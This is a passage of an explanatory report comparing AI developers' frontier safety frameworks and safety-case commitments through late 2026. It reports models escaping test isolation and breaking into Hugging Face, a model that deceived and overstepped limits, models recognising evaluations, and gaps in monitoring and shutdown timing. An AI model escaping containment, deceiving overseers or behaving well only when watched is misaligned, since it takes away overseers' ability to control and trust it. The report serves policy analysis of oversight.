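| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | External deployment | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | External deployment | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, systematically and substantially enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | External deployment | Yes |
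| Research acceleration | Has already helped AI progress accelerate substantially from historical rates | External deployment and high-risk internal deployment | Yes |
| Research automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | External deployment and high-risk internal deployment | Yes |
| Tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help the same people enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant, but not severe, harm | External deployment | No |
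| Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control | External deployment and high-risk internal deployment | No |

At the misuse levels, Google lets its employees use a model before anyone has written a safety case. Google argues that background checks, access restrictions and similar controls sufficiently reduce the risk of insider misuse.

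At the research levels, high-risk internal deployments also need prior approval, meaning uses that could make a severe threat possible. Google's examples are building the company's security infrastructure and automating machine-learning research. Version 3.0 covered "large scale" internal deployments instead. The new wording is probably better, because a small team could do a lot of damage by giving a misaligned model control of security systems, though Google also decides which uses are high-risk.

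None of these thresholds requires Google to stop training. If a model reached all five Critical Capability Levels, Google could keep developing it without writing a safety case, as long as it judged the weights adequately secure.

The rule on internal use also has a timing problem, because a model reaches the acceleration level only when it "has been used" to speed up AI development. By then, some of the use that the safety case is meant to govern has already happened. The automation level avoids this problem because it depends on what a model can do. Google also commits to a full capability assessment only before a new model's first external deployment. It says that it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", and it can judge the research levels from its own rate of progress as well as from tests. But it sets no deadline for assessing a model that it never deploys externally.

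Google may skip the capability assessment for small external deployments, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers. The governance body must first find that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. A safety case is still part of that decision if the model has reached a Critical Capability Level.

### Why the lower thresholds need no safety case

Google introduced Tracked Capability Levels to identify harm that is "significant but not severe". Its definition of a safety case covers only severe risks at Critical Capability Levels, so a model at a tracked level does not need a safety case. Google still has to assess the residual risk and get internal approval before the deployments in the table.

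The line between the two kinds of threshold is unclear, though. A member of the research organisation GovAI, reviewing the update in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, points out that the two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe". Google doesn't explain what separates them in practice. If a model could help an amateur carry out an attack that killed 50 people, an outsider couldn't tell whether Google had committed to producing a safety case for it.

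Version 3.0 defined the stealth threshold in almost the same way, as a Critical Capability Level for misalignment, but Google called it illustrative and attached no rule for accepting the risk. The threshold now has such a rule, along with periodic assessments that take account of high-risk internal uses. Google can satisfy the rule either by reducing the risk with safeguards or by finding that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

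Google has made this threshold more binding but placed it in the lower category, so a model that might significantly undermine human control needs no safety case unless it also reaches a Critical Capability Level. Google has also removed a second illustrative level, for models that could undermine control even while the company monitored their reasoning. The GovAI reviewer welcomes the tracked levels overall but finds the stealth definition "notably vague" and considers stealth arguably the most important level to get right.

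### Who decides, and whom Google tells

Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify. The three-sentence governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, and procedures for escalating disputes. As the GovAI reviewer notes, it does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Anthropic, by contrast, names the two executives who must approve a Risk Report.

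Google doesn't guarantee outsiders a part in the process. It may involve external experts "as needed" when a model crosses an alert threshold, but it doesn't say when they would be needed, what they would see, or whether anyone would have to answer their objections.

Google also makes no promise to publish a safety case, in full or in summary. Its only disclosure commitment is that, if it judges that a model at a Critical Capability Level poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities where doing so would help make frontier AI safer. Google DeepMind (2025) announced nearly the same aim with version 2.0.

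Google's aim of sharing information with governments would rarely lead it to share a successful safety case. If the governance body accepts the argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable, Google will presumably regard the risk as mitigated, and the aim will no longer apply. Authorities would mostly hear about models for which the argument had failed or did not yet exist. Even then, Google lists only model characteristics, test results and plans for safeguards as information it may share, subject to confidentiality.

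### What Google has published about its models

In practice, Google publishes more than the framework requires. It issues model cards (its name for system cards) and longer reports on how it applied the framework to particular models. The framework requires neither, so it sets no deadline for them. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card. Critics said this broke commitments the company had made to the US government and at an international summit.

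For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind published a separate framework report describing a structured risk assessment under version 3 of the framework. In February, it published the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) for the next model in the series. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, reports in its summary, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the Critical Capability Level. Google therefore did not need a safety case on cyberattacks to release it.

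Google launched Gemini 4 Argon more cautiously. On 30 September 2026, it said that it would give the model only a limited release for now and not open it to the general public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On 13 October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's approach to safety and security for the model.

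Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, is much longer than a typical model card. It assesses the model against both kinds of threshold and includes sections on independent external testing for each area of misuse, although the framework requires no such testing. It also covers how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, and whether the model recognised tests for dangerous weapons knowledge and deliberately did badly on them. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was taking over some components. The finding suggests that Google did not think Argon had reached the acceleration level.

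No heading in the first ninety pages of the report contains the term "safety case". The nearest equivalent is a ten-page assessment of the risk of losing control of the model. It has its own scope and a list of key assumptions, as a safety case should. Google would have had to produce a safety case only if it found that Argon had reached a Critical Capability Level.

Google does not appear to have published any safety case that it used to approve a release, at least not under the name "safety case". Its researchers published one about scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but as research. That was an inability case, which argues that a model lacks a dangerous ability, whereas Google's framework calls for a safety case once a model has the ability.

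On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Carbon as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has no entry for Carbon, and none dated between Argon's on 13 October and the newest on 5 November. Google may have documented Carbon elsewhere. Its models have been close to the Critical Capability Level for cyberattacks since at least 2025, so it matters whether Carbon has reached it. If Carbon comes from the same foundational training run as Argon, version 3.1 requires a new capability assessment only if Google believes that its earlier reasons for accepting the risk may no longer hold.

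## What does OpenAI promise?

In guidelines from September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should write a safety case before they train a dangerous model any further. Part of this proposal is still only an aspiration. OpenAI came to safety cases later than Google DeepMind, and Google instead promises a safety case before it releases such a model.

OpenAI's firmer promises are older and do not use the term "safety case". They are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety framework, which dates from December 2023. The current text is version 2, of 15 April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version by early December. (A separate Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, explains how the company meets new legal requirements and leaves the Preparedness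 Framework as the foundation.)

### The High and Critical thresholds

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, while one at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented danger.

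| Area | High: what the model can do | What OpenAI requires at High | Critical: what the model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Give meaningful help to people with basic technical training in creating known threats | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a threat without human help |
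| Cyberattacks | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
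| AI self-improvement | Help as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher would have helped in 2024 | Security controls | Fully automate AI research |

At the Critical level in any of the three areas, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be good enough. This goes further than Google's framework, which would let Google keep training a model that had reached every threshold. Version 2 does not specify the safeguards, because OpenAI had no Critical models at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one.

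To judge how much a model helps with biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools people had in 2021, before ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore can't rate a model below High on the grounds that a rival's chatbot already gives the same help, though it may consider rivals' models later, when it judges how strong the safeguards need to be.

Other parts of the definitions are looser. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, points out that the High threshold for biological weapons could mean helping one novice in ten thousand or helping all of them. The High threshold for cyberattacks depends on automation, but the critique warns that AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work.

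OpenAI's rules on self-improvement are weak at the High level and demanding at the Critical level. If a model could act as a capable engineer for every researcher at OpenAI, the company would have to protect it from theft but would not have to show that it was safe to use, unless it was also High for cyberattacks. One sign of Critical self-improvement is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. In OpenAI's example, a jump between generations of models that took about 20 weeks in 2024 would take four. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, so accelerating progress would probably cross it well before OpenAI's, although the companies measure from different starting points.

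### Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports

OpenAI's decision makers work from two documents. The company says this arrangement parallels Anthropic's policy at the time, but Anthropic has since replaced its two documents with Risk Reports.

A Capabilities Report covers what a model can do. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, gives it the best tools available, and compares the scores with levels set in advance. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or red-teaming by experts.

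If the model is below High, OpenAI needs no Safeguards Report, and the Capabilities Report serves as an inability case. That case may be weak. People keep finding better ways to use models, so OpenAI treats its test results as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do in real use. The April 2025 critique objects that the purpose of such tests is to find an upper limit. OpenAI could estimate one by adding a safety buffer to its results, as Google does with its alert thresholds, but the framework does not mention a buffer.

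A Safeguards Report should list the ways a particular deployment could lead to severe harm, match each one with safeguards and security controls, explain how well those work, assess the residual risk, and note any important limits of the information.

Suppose OpenAI had built the assistant in the bioweapons example. The tests showed that it gives novices real help, so it would be rated High. In the Safeguards Report, staff might show that the model reliably refuses novices who ask for help openly. For novices who use jailbreaks, they could report what the red team achieved, how quickly the company detects dangerous users and how fast it fixes new jailbreaks. To address theft of the model's weights, they would describe the security controls.

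OpenAI suggests several claims that such evidence might support. On misuse, it might claim that users cannot get the dangerous help, that OpenAI would catch them before they did too much harm, or that everyone with access is trustworthy. On misalignment, it might claim that the model cannot act on its own, that the model has good values, that it reliably follows instructions, that people and other AI systems would catch any harmful action, or that the model lacks the access it would need to do harm.

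### How close the reports come to a safety case

A Safeguards Report has much of what a safety case needs. It concerns one deployment, it links claims to evidence, and its authors have to judge how much risk remains, which is not required for a system card. OpenAI uses the phrase "Safeguards case" once in the framework, where it says the case must still hold if a model turns out to undermine its own safeguards.

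But OpenAI does not define the top claim. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but doesn't explain how much is sufficient, so the company in the bioweapons example would have no limit to compare its estimate of added deaths with. The critique calls the High standard "super vague" and complains that OpenAI never specifies the level of assurance it needs, which makes the framework less of a commitment.

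OpenAI also doesn't specify how many claims a report has to establish for each route to harm, only that it needs "one or more". Some of the claims about misalignment are hard to support with the tests OpenAI proposes. To show that a model has good values, for example, OpenAI suggests that red-teamers try to provoke bad behaviour and that staff check the record of earlier models. According to the critique, a scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occur during testing. If a model misbehaved once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks would have only about a 1% chance of catching it.

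Finally, OpenAI lists what a Safeguards Report should contain but does not require an explicit argument connecting these parts. A team could write such an argument under OpenAI's headings, but it would also comply if it only listed its safeguards and test scores in a table and added a short verdict on the residual risk.

### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. The final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates.

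Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. It can make decisions without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster".

The board has more power, at least on paper. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But neither has to approve a release in advance, so it goes ahead unless the board steps in. The critic expects leadership to do as it likes and doubts that objections from the group, the committee or the board would succeed.

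OpenAI has promised not to release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. But the chief executive decides whether they do, and the word "sufficiently" leaves him a lot of discretion. This limits how far the reports can prevent a release.

### What OpenAI publishes, and what outsiders review

OpenAI does not promise to publish either report. It promises to release information about its results for "major deployments", including which tests it ran, what they showed in each area and why it decided to deploy. For a model above High, it must also describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarise this information where necessary, for example to protect safety or intellectual property. Anthropic has to disclose that each redaction exists, but OpenAI's framework has no such rule.

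The framework sets no deadline for publication. OpenAI said in the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it would continue to publish its findings with each frontier model release, as it had for GPT-4o, o1 and others. This promise does not clearly extend to models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though the framework requires the company to test internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information.

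OpenAI promises less external review in version 2 than in the 2023 version, which committed it to having qualified, independent third parties audit its evaluations. Under version 2, third parties test a model or its safeguards only if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. The Safety Advisory Group can also choose to ask independent experts for their opinion. The critique calls the new wording "weaker but more honest" because its author thinks OpenAI had ignored the old commitment.

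### From Hugging Face to Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its models, with reduced safeguards, when they got past the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they then broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities. Most of the duties in Version 2 are tied to deployment, but these models did their damage during a test.

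On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the break-in, was Critical for cybersecurity. It had rated its earlier models no higher than High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes stricter security for its strongest models and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. It also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

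On 18 August, OpenAI announced it would rewrite the framework. A passage quoted in the newsletter thezvi calls for a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing text. OpenAI had already paused about two weeks of training, and it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) also reported. Altman explained that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Constantin reports that OpenAI required new monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to the computing power OpenAI needs.

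On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in its post "Path to Astra". The designation triggered the strictest rule in version 2, which requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But by late September the company had been planning to release another version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, so any halt was evidently short.

OpenAI may still have kept its promise. Version 2 doesn't say where the company has to specify the safeguards or in how much detail, so a list of new controls in a blog post might be enough. But OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became this capable, and it didn't. The framework therefore has no Critical standard against which readers can check Astra's safeguards.

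### A safety case before training continues

OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training on 28 September. They concern reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model attempt tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed. During this training, a model may already be running code and using tools, and it can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. A safety case written just before release comes too late to prevent harm during training.

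OpenAI writes that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier run of this kind continues. Ideally, the documentation would qualify as a safety case. It acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's process. The safety case has to cover how the team trains the model to be aligned, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the case, assesses the risk independently and presents both in a dissenting report. The training team has to reply, which is important because a team under pressure to start a run could otherwise ignore the criticism.

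The safety case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the training run. On paper, this is a much stronger check than the Safety Advisory Group, and neither Anthropic nor Google has a comparable rule for training.

All the reviewers work for OpenAI, though, and some of them are also responsible for making the training succeed. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI tries to balance this by holding the senior leaders in charge of a run accountable, including in their performance reviews, for its safety case and for the response to any incident. It is also unclear whether Altman could overrule a veto. Version 2 gives him all final decisions, and OpenAI is still writing the framework that might settle this.

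Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, so staff would not have to make the hard decision to stop an expensive run over an ambiguous warning. If someone discovered a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI would start a plan to pause all the affected runs. It would also need to be able to trace where a misaligned model's output had gone, for example into training data for other models. Automatic pauses depend on monitoring, so they would not have stopped the unmonitored model that broke into Hugging Face.

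After a severe incident, OpenAI would investigate how the misaligned behaviour arose and notify affected outsiders as soon as possible. Employees could request the original records. After the investigation, OpenAI would publish its findings and the changes it had made.

OpenAI does not appear to promise to publish the safety case itself. Internal overseers, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, would be able to see it, and auditors would get enough access to check it. Wallstreetcn reported on 23 September that OpenAI would let outside organisations assess safety during training and development, so some outsiders may see the evidence. But the public would mostly learn about a safety case only after it failed badly enough to cause an incident.

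### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, explaining that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did badly on alignment tests and was more likely than its predecessors to deceive and to overstep its limits to get a task done (summarised in Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

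This is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model it has already scheduled for release, but weaker evidence that its documents determine its release decisions, because the Preparedness Framework sets no passing standard for alignment tests. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An outsider could not tell from the framework alone whether the model had improved or the company had lowered its standard.

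Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks no private company should be the one to make it. OpenAI has since proposed thresholds at which every leading developer would have to show adequate safeguards, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

### What is in force

OpenAI is reportedly putting the September guidelines into practice internally and expects to keep revising them, but this falls short of a commitment. OpenAI wrote that safety documentation "should be required", which leaves it free to continue a run without that documentation while it works out the details.

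| What OpenAI has said it will do | Status in early December 2026 | Will the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a Capabilities Report before deployment, and a Safeguards Report at High | In force since April 2025 | Main findings only, for major deployments |
| Halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards | In force since April 2025 | No promise |
| Monitor reinforcement learning on its most capable models | In force since August 2026 | No apparent promise |
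| Document safety before a frontier training run continues, with a dissenting report and individual vetoes | Guideline that OpenAI is putting into practice | No apparent promise |
| Pause training automatically when nobody answers an urgent alert | Guideline that OpenAI is putting into practice | No apparent promise |
| Make the documentation good enough to be a safety case | Aspiration | No apparent promise |
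| Publish the findings after a severe misalignment incident | Guideline that OpenAI is putting into practice | Yes, once the investigation ends |
| Replace version 2 of the Preparedness Framework | Announced in August 2026, apparently not done | – |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives the best recent account of what the company does in practice. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. When staff use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. For public release, it adds protections against large-scale misuse. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training takes place without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also cut off the output of models in research within 35 seconds of an order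 to stop. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a related tool from 9 November, Control Room, for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

All this could be useful evidence in a safety case for a training run. But it describes OpenAI's general practice, and a safety case would have to show that the practice is good enough for a particular model. For example, the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. If an alert takes 30 minutes to arrive and a staff member needs another ten to understand it, the model has had more than 40 minutes to act. OpenAI would have to argue that a model as good at hacking as Astra could not do severe harm in that time.

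## What do other developers promise, and how do outside assessors rate them all?

Among the other developers, Meta promises to publish the most, and Microsoft comes closest to requiring a written argument that a model is safe enough before releasing it. xAI and Amazon also require some kind of internal decision before release, but promise the public much less. Four leading developers in China and Europe had published no safety framework by June 2026.

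### Meta

The current version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. For each danger, Meta describes catastrophic outcomes and scenarios that could lead to them, such as a small group of fairly unskilled people learning to carry out complex biological work. A model is High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any of these scenarios. It is Critical if further development alone could do so, or if the model would be the essential factor in a scenario and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned deployment. Meta may release a High or Critical model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". It may develop a Critical model further only if the catastrophic risks are acceptable.

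Meta's main document is the preparedness report, which it promises to publish for every frontier release, whether or not the model has crossed a threshold. In it, Meta must describe the test results and safeguards, explain why it decided to deploy, and give enough evidence to justify its rating of the residual risk. This goes further than a system card because Meta must argue publicly for a conclusion. Meta may redact trade secrets, among other things, but it must explain its reasons as far as it safely can.

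Meta's Chief AI Officer must approve each deployment but also oversees the whole process of testing models and adding safeguards, so no independent approval is required. Meta consults outside experts "where appropriate" but does not promise that they will review the report. The report can also come out after the release, since Meta promises it only "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". For models used only inside the company, Meta says it will give the relevant authorities a summary of its risk assessments "as appropriate", but it does not promise to publish one.

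Meta uses the term "safety cases" twice, both times about loss of control. If demanding tests suggest that a model could contribute to a loss-of-control scenario, Meta will use safety cases, along with other analysis, to decide whether the model is High or Critical. It also plans to develop safety cases before any model reaches that point. Using safety cases to classify a model is odd, because they normally support a decision to go ahead. Meta doesn't specify who would review them or whether the public would see them.

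Meta has weakened its instructions for models that reach the High and Critical thresholds. In the previous version, the instruction was "Stop" at Critical and "Do not release" at High. According to the change log, they are now "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". Meta also made the thresholds easier to reach, so more models will count as High or Critical. Its main standard used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, but a substantial contribution is now enough.

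### What Meta has published about its Muse models

Meta has published at least three reports under the new framework. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the first on 8 April, the day Meta launched the model Muse Spark. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, so readers may have waited almost three weeks for the full argument behind the decision to launch.

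Meta claims in the report that Muse Spark poses "moderate or lower" risk when people use it through the company's own assistant. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta rated the model High before safeguards because it scored well above the expert baseline on tests of practical laboratory troubleshooting. Meta therefore could not make an inability case, and instead made what amounts to a control case based on refusals of dangerous requests and monitoring for persistent misuse. For cyberattacks, Meta relied mainly on the model's limited abilities, and for loss of control it also considered how the model tends to behave.

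This is broadly structured like a safety case, though Meta doesn't call it one. The hard part is inferring residual risk from refusal rates. The deployed system refused 98% of the requests in BioTIER, a test that includes questions relevant to biological weapons. That is far better than the framework's example standard, which is 80%, or 40% when testers use a typical set of jailbreaks. A system could therefore meet the example standard while giving dangerous answers to 60% of jailbreak requests. For the company in the bioweapons example, whether such a system was safe enough would depend on how much its answers helped a novice, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

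The framework also gives an example limit for a test called Agentic Misalignment, in which a model working as an agent has opportunities to take harmful actions. The limit is a rate of 50%. Muse Spark's rate was 47.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored zero. Meta published the limit on the day it launched the model, and outsiders can't tell whether it had the model's result in mind. (The limit applies only to models with certain abilities, which Muse Spark may have lacked.)

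Meta had outsiders test the model. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any model it had examined before. This could undermine the evidence on loss of control, since a model might behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. Meta followed up and found that recognising tests had some effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities. It also acknowledged that behavioural tests alone could not rule out a model clever enough to make its results look credible. Meta deserves credit for publishing such an awkward finding, but the outside testing was not a review of the report's whole argument.

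In its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta assessed a version that reasons for longer and concluded that the same risk ratings applied. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026), which covers the next version, Meta could no longer rule out that the model was High risk for cyberattacks before safeguards. The model's score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, had risen from 65.4% to 92.9%. Within about three months, Meta had to stop arguing that its model lacked dangerous hacking abilities and rely on an argument about safeguards instead, just as it was opening the model to outside developers. The rate on the misalignment test had fallen from 47.7% to 1.1%.

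### Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff first run general benchmarks in areas such as reasoning and software engineering. A model that does well enough gets a deeper assessment, and Microsoft rates its dangerous abilities low, medium, high or critical. Staff then send the results to the executives responsible for AI governance, with a recommendation "setting out the case" for deployment. Staff must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy it securely. The executives, or their delegates, make the final decision. Microsoft promises to publish the model's risk rating and information about its abilities and tests, but not the recommendation.

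Microsoft doesn't use the term "safety case", but it requires a written argument about a model's risk, which someone must accept before the model is deployed. Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot reduce enough. The argument relies on risk ratings, which are imprecise because they depend on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". Microsoft lists loss of control and harmful manipulation among the dangers it tracks, but it has not yet set thresholds for either. Internal experts, who must be independent of the team that built the model, decide whether to have outsiders run tests or review Microsoft's own.

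Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* dates from around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and Amazon does not appear to have replaced it. Its thresholds are high. A model reaches the weapons threshold if it would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by giving materially more help than other public tools offer. It reaches the AI research threshold only if it can replace human researchers completely. The testing team must then report to the senior vice president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders approve the safeguards and review a report on how well they work before making a "go/no-go decision".

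Amazon has a gate too, but it doesn't require either report to include an argument that the residual risk is acceptable. The framework doesn't stop Amazon from continuing to train a model that has reached a threshold, or from using it internally. Amazon promises that when it launches a frontier model, it will publish "information about" the safety evaluation, though that information could be very little. In practice, it has published evaluations of at least two Nova models in all three areas it tracks.

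On paper, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, sets the broadest condition of the four. xAI, which makes the Grok models, says it will develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must make this judgement before any public release. But xAI gives no numbers for acceptable risk, does not identify who decides, and does not define the "risk tiers" it mentions. It promises to document the results of its assessments, but not to publish them or have outsiders review them.

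xAI used to offer more precision. It described both xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, as setting out quantitative thresholds, against which outsiders could compare its releases. The new version borrows much of its vocabulary from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so xAI may have written it mainly with regulators in mind.

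### The remaining frameworks, and companies without one

METR also lists frameworks from G42, the chipmaker NVIDIA, Canada's Cohere, South Korea's Naver, and Magic, an American startup. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, NVIDIA, Naver and Magic do not document an executive dedicated to risk, while Cohere and G42 mention a similar role but don't describe it in detail. All five are vague about how much risk they would tolerate. If one of them wrote a safety case, it would be hard to know what the document had to prove, and in at least three of the companies it would be unclear who had to be convinced.

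DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in France, had published no framework by 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) and Mistral had promised to publish one by early 2025 when they signed the Seoul commitments. Alibaba was, however, more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and Z.ai answered the institute's survey. The institute attributes the three Chinese companies' ratings largely to regulation in China rather than to their own leadership on safety.

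### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

Lily Stelling and colleagues wrote the 2025 study of frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that work. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they gave a score, quoted the relevant text, explained their reasoning and suggested improvements.

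Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. By the study's calculation, a company that copied the best promise any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. To see how copying raises the score, suppose there were only two criteria, with equal weight. One company scores 75% and 0%, and another scores 0% and 50%. Their overall scores are 37.5% and 25%, but a company that copied the better promise on each would score 62.5%.

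| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best promises |
|---|---|---|
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

This is good evidence against a company that calls a particular promise impractical, because a competitor has already made it. It is weaker evidence that one company could make all the promises, since the burdens would add up. The gap is widest in governance, perhaps because companies can copy committees and audits from other industries, while methods for analysing the risks of AI are still new. But even the imaginary company that copied everyone would miss almost half the marks. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

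The study treats a safety case as one kind of "assurance process", which gives positive evidence of safety when security and safeguards against misuse are not enough. Assurance falls under reducing risks, where the median score is 21%. Several other criteria cover parts of a safety case under different names. For example, a company should state its risk tolerance as a probability and severity of harm, which could serve as the top claim of a safety case. It should then pair each warning sign with a required strength of safeguards, and use a model of the risk to show why those safeguards keep the risk within the tolerance.

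In the bioweapons example, the tolerance is 20 added deaths a year. The warning sign is the test showing that the model can help novices. The requirement might be a minimum time for a red team to extract an answer, and the uplift model connects that time to the number of deaths. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a tolerance, often because they relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable".

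These scores are dated. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that earned it 34%, and Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all published new versions of theirs in 2026. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Meta's new change log makes such changes easy to spot.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

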